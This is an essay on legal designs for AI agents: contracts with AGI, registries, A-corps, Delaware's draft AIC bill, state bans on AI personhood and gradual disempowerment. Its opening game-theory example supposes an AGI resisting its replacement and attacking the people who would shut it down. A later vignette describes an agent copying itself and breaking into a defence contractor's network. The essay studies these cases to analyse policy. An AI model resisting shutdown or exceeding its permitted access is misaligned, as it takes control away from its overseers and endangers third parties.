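Suppose an AGI shares 40% of its owner's goals, and the owner would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. The AGI can't achieve its goals if it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist. That gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. The invented payoffs below illustrate this problem. For people, "attack" means shutting the AGI down or reprogramming it.

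| | AGI stays peaceful | AGI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | People 3, AGI 3 | People 0, AGI 5 |
| People attack | People 5, AGI 0 | People 1, AGI 1 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had attacked.

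Threatening to punish the AGI would not help much, since it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down might not help either, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI becomes more powerful. Such a right would also benefit the AGI only at people's expense.

Both sides gain from trade. An AGI might develop a cancer treatment in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce billions of ordinary contracts like this, though they couldn't enforce a single peace treaty, because a successful attack would leave nobody to sue. Suppose trade is worth 1 to each side every year, and each side values next year's gain at 90% of this year's. Trade is then worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, which raises the payoff from peace from 3 to 13, while the payoff from attacking a peaceful partner stays at 5.

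This gives each side a good reason to stay peaceful, but only if it expects the other to do the same. If one side attacks, the other still does better by attacking too (1 instead of 0). Contracts therefore make peace possible but do not guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein do not call them a panacea.

The argument also depends on people having something to sell. In the example, future trade has to be worth more than 2 to the AGI. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AGI better than people at everything could gain by leaving less valuable tasks to them, because its own time would be worth so much. Economists call this comparative advantage. It implies that some trade is worthwhile, but not that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AGI would gain more from trading with people than from taking their land and electricity.

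Giving an AGI property could also make an attack by the AGI more likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading would usually outweigh this risk. That is plausible while people can still seriously harm the AGI, but less plausible once the AGI could win easily.

The safety case applies mainly to AI that is too capable to control reliably but still has something to gain from people. It doesn't apply to an agent that an employer can safely switch off, and a well-aligned system would stay peaceful without being paid. An ageing country short of workers would gain more from trading with AI, but it would also lose more if an AI system could legally refuse to renew a contract to run its hospitals.

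### Identity, records and licences

To enforce a contract with an AI agent, someone has to know which agent made it. Hadfield and Koh point out that people and companies rely on a registration system that AI agents lack. A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts, and people need official identities to use many public services.

One way to make agents accountable is for governments to require a registered person or company to answer for everything an agent does. But courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may have little idea how it will do so. Alternatively, governments could treat the agent as a legal person, as they do a corporation. The agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize.

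Markets would also need records of how agents had behaved. A permanent record discourages cheating, but it could shut out a useful agent after one accident. It could also lead everyone to hire the few agents with long records, leaving new agents no chance to build their own. Agents might falsify or trade their records. Some agents might need a licence, for example to give legal advice or manage a power grid, much as some human professionals do.

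### Companies that people own and AI runs

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a company form that combines both approaches. The paper begins with an imagined case in which someone asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems has connected to a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

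The case raises two problems. The authorities need to know which *person* is answerable, a problem Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. The authorities also need to know which AI systems were acting together towards the same goal, so that a penalty affects the systems that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues call this thick identity.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which works as follows:

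1. A person registers the company, and its ownership is public.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secure digital key. Only actions approved with that key count as the company's own.
3. The manager can give other agents limited permissions, for example to spend up to $100.
4. Anyone dealing with an agent checks its permission against a public registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. If the company causes harm, the victim can sue it and collect from its assets.

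Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through competition. An AI manager that gave its key to agents with different goals would risk losing the company's money. Careless companies would fail, and those whose agents worked together would survive.

Under the A-corp proposal, AI agents that deal with the public would eventually have to act through A-corps. Customers could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated van has no such choice.

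The public registry is the most useful part of the proposal for a country short of workers, because it would let businesses use one another's agents with less risk. It is less certain that lawsuits would deter the AI managers. If the owner takes all the profit, a fine costs the owner money but may not affect the AI manager's goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might pay their AI managers by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own purposes. That would strengthen the deterrent but leave less for people, as in the example where agents keep half their output.

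### Delaware's proposal

Delaware may become the first US state to test something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage the company, which could own property, sign contracts and go to court. The company would have one owner, called its member, who would be entitled to its profits, and the agent would own nothing.

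Delaware would allow AICs only in a 30-month trial, and each test could last up to two years. A committee including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would choose the participants, and could exempt them from particular state rules if the responsible agencies agreed. AICs could not engage in banking. They would have to tell anyone they dealt with that the test was temporary and that the state did not endorse it.

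During the trial, AICs could test their services only with companies and other organisations, since the draft's definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. An AIC could keep a nursing home's books, for example, but could not sell services directly to the residents. This restriction would protect the public from some mistakes, but the trial would provide less evidence about services for older people.

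The most disputed provision protects owners from an AIC's debts. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that it works like the protection in any limited liability company. But when a human manager of an ordinary company defrauds someone, the victim can often sue the manager as well as the company, whereas an AI manager has no money of its own and can't go to prison.

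Suppose an agent does work worth $60,000 a year and has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm. The average harm is $100,000 a year, so an owner who had to pay for all of it would not use the agent. If limited liability capped the owner's loss at the $200,000 held in the company, the expected loss would be $20,000, which would encourage the owner to use the agent even though it does more harm than good.

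The draft reduces this problem by requiring owners to keep an AIC's assets above its debts by a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets. Owners lose their protection if they use the company for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or let it do business outside its stated purpose. If a large court judgment left the AIC short of money, the owner would have to add more, and creditors could enforce that requirement. Read literally, that requirement could make the owner pay the whole judgment despite the protection, so a court might have to decide which rule prevails.

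In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will do business with or without a legal form, and that without one they will do it offshore and anonymously. This is a good argument for registering agents, but not for protecting their owners from liability. Both authors have an interest in the proposal. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, has said that fees from AICs would help the state's budget. Company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue.

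James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October and warned of possible federal legislation, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection for owners too generous. Outsiders would also find the trial hard to judge, because the records participants submit would be exempt from public-records law, although the committee would have to publish a final report.

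Quinn reports that the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need the support of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Laws against AI personhood

By contrast, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against legal status for AI since 2022. The table gives the latest reported status of the main bills.

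| State | Position | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law enacted in 2022 | September 2026 |
| North Dakota | Law enacted in 2023 | September 2026 |
| Utah | Law enacted in 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law enacted | September 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the state House 94–2 in March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 pending | June 2026 |
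| Missouri | Bill pending | June 2026 |

AI systems had no legal rights in these states before, so the laws have little immediate effect. They mainly prevent judges from recognising AI as a legal person later. Ohio's bill would go further by declaring that no AI system is conscious. Newer bills like this also state that AI can't marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm.

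None of these laws stops an employer from using an AI agent to fill a vacancy, so a state can reject AI personhood and still benefit from AI labour. A ban on AI holding corporate office could, however, conflict with Delaware's idea of an AI manager. The four enacted laws don't address whether AI agents can run a company. Arbel and colleagues point out that Tennessee has passed a separate law recognising companies governed partly by software.

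Some supporters of the bans have religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, says that only humans are made in God's image. A more widely shared concern is that companies will blame their software for harm they caused. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wants to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents "onto the AI". Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that rights or legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

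Supporters of A-corps can reply that their registry would make human responsibility clearer by tracing every action to a named owner. But naming the owner isn't enough if the owner doesn't have to pay. The Pope's objection therefore applies less to registration than to limited liability, and most of all to an AI company with no human owner.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries about companies of that last kind. In *Nexus* (2024), he points out that the law already treats companies as persons, but until now people have always made their decisions. An AI running a company could make money and use it to lobby politicians for more rights. A-corps would need human owners, and under Delaware's draft one AIC could not own another. These rules would ensure that every company had an owner, but an owner who approved everything the AI manager proposed would provide little control. The law professor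 Lynn LoPucki goes further and argues for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would be most useful to criminals.

AI Frontiers' commentary, by contrast, argues that blanket bans are premature, because an AI system with assets to lose might be easier to deter and a vote can't settle whether AI is conscious. It suggests banning particular activities instead, such as voting or holding bank accounts. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost proposes that a ban expire after ten years unless legislators renew it. That would address the concern about liability now and let legislators reconsider if the science changed.

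One drawback of expiry clauses is that AI companies would have ten years to grow richer and lobby against renewal. But it is easier to grant a right later than to take it back from an AI system that has used it to accumulate property, which is a reason to wait before letting AI agents own assets, even if a permanent ban goes too far.

### If governments no longer need people's work

AI labour could weaken people's political position even if no AI system owned anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on the work and taxes of people who can strike, refuse to cooperate or leave. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, governments would have less reason to listen to ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments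 are often less responsive to their citizens.

This objection applies directly to the substitution argument, because AI agents would make a smaller workforce less of a problem for the government by making the government less dependent on workers. Banning AI agents from owning property would not remove the danger, which comes from their work rather than their legal status. A few human owners could gain the political power that other people lost.

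People can keep political power without supplying most of a government's income. Most retired people do no paid work, yet governments in ageing countries spend a great deal on them, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. And Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil. But strong democratic institutions were already in place in both cases, and retired people still live among workers on whom the government depends. Nobody has yet seen what happens when most citizens of every age are economically unnecessary.

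Arbel and colleagues reply to the same objection by arguing that, without A-corps, the income from automation might go to a few AI companies, whereas governments could tax A-corps and spread the money widely. They add that people could still vote for limits on AI. A-corps therefore need not make inequality worse, but this reply depends on votes keeping their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

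Ageing countries would have some time to respond, because people do most of the work for now and the jobs that are hardest for AI, such as hands-on care, will keep governments dependent on human workers for longer. Governments could use that time to pass laws giving citizens a share of AI income that would not depend on their bargaining power as workers.

### Choosing a legal form

The designs differ mainly in who keeps the agents' earnings and who pays when something goes wrong.

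| Design | Who keeps the earnings | Who pays for harm | What it adds for a country short of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registered to a liable person or company | The registered owner | The owner, in full | Agents can trade, and victims know whom to sue |
| Delaware's AIC | The owner | The company, and the owner in some cases | A company can operate without a human manager |
| A-corp | The owner, who may let the AI manager use some assets | The company, and the owner in some cases | Quick checks on an agent's identity and permissions |
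| AI as a legal person | The AI system, perhaps with a share for its developer | The AI system, up to what it owns | More output, if ownership makes agents more productive |

If each agent is registered to an owner who is liable for it, an employer has nearly everything needed to fill a vacancy. The agent can order supplies, sign routine contracts and pay bills, while the income stays with people. Full liability would make agents too expensive to use mainly when their expected harm exceeds the value of their work. An agent that does $60,000 of work a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing $1 million of harm would be worth using, because its expected harm is $10,000 a year.

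Small firms might not be able to risk a $1 million loss, however useful the agent. They could buy insurance, as they do for vehicles, if insurers had enough accident records to set a price. Where the risk is too uncertain to insure, a government that badly needed the work could cover losses above a fixed amount. It would then be paying openly for a public benefit instead of leaving victims to bear the cost. Limited liability for AI companies would be easier to justify once those records existed and the companies had to hold enough money to cover the harm they were likely to cause.
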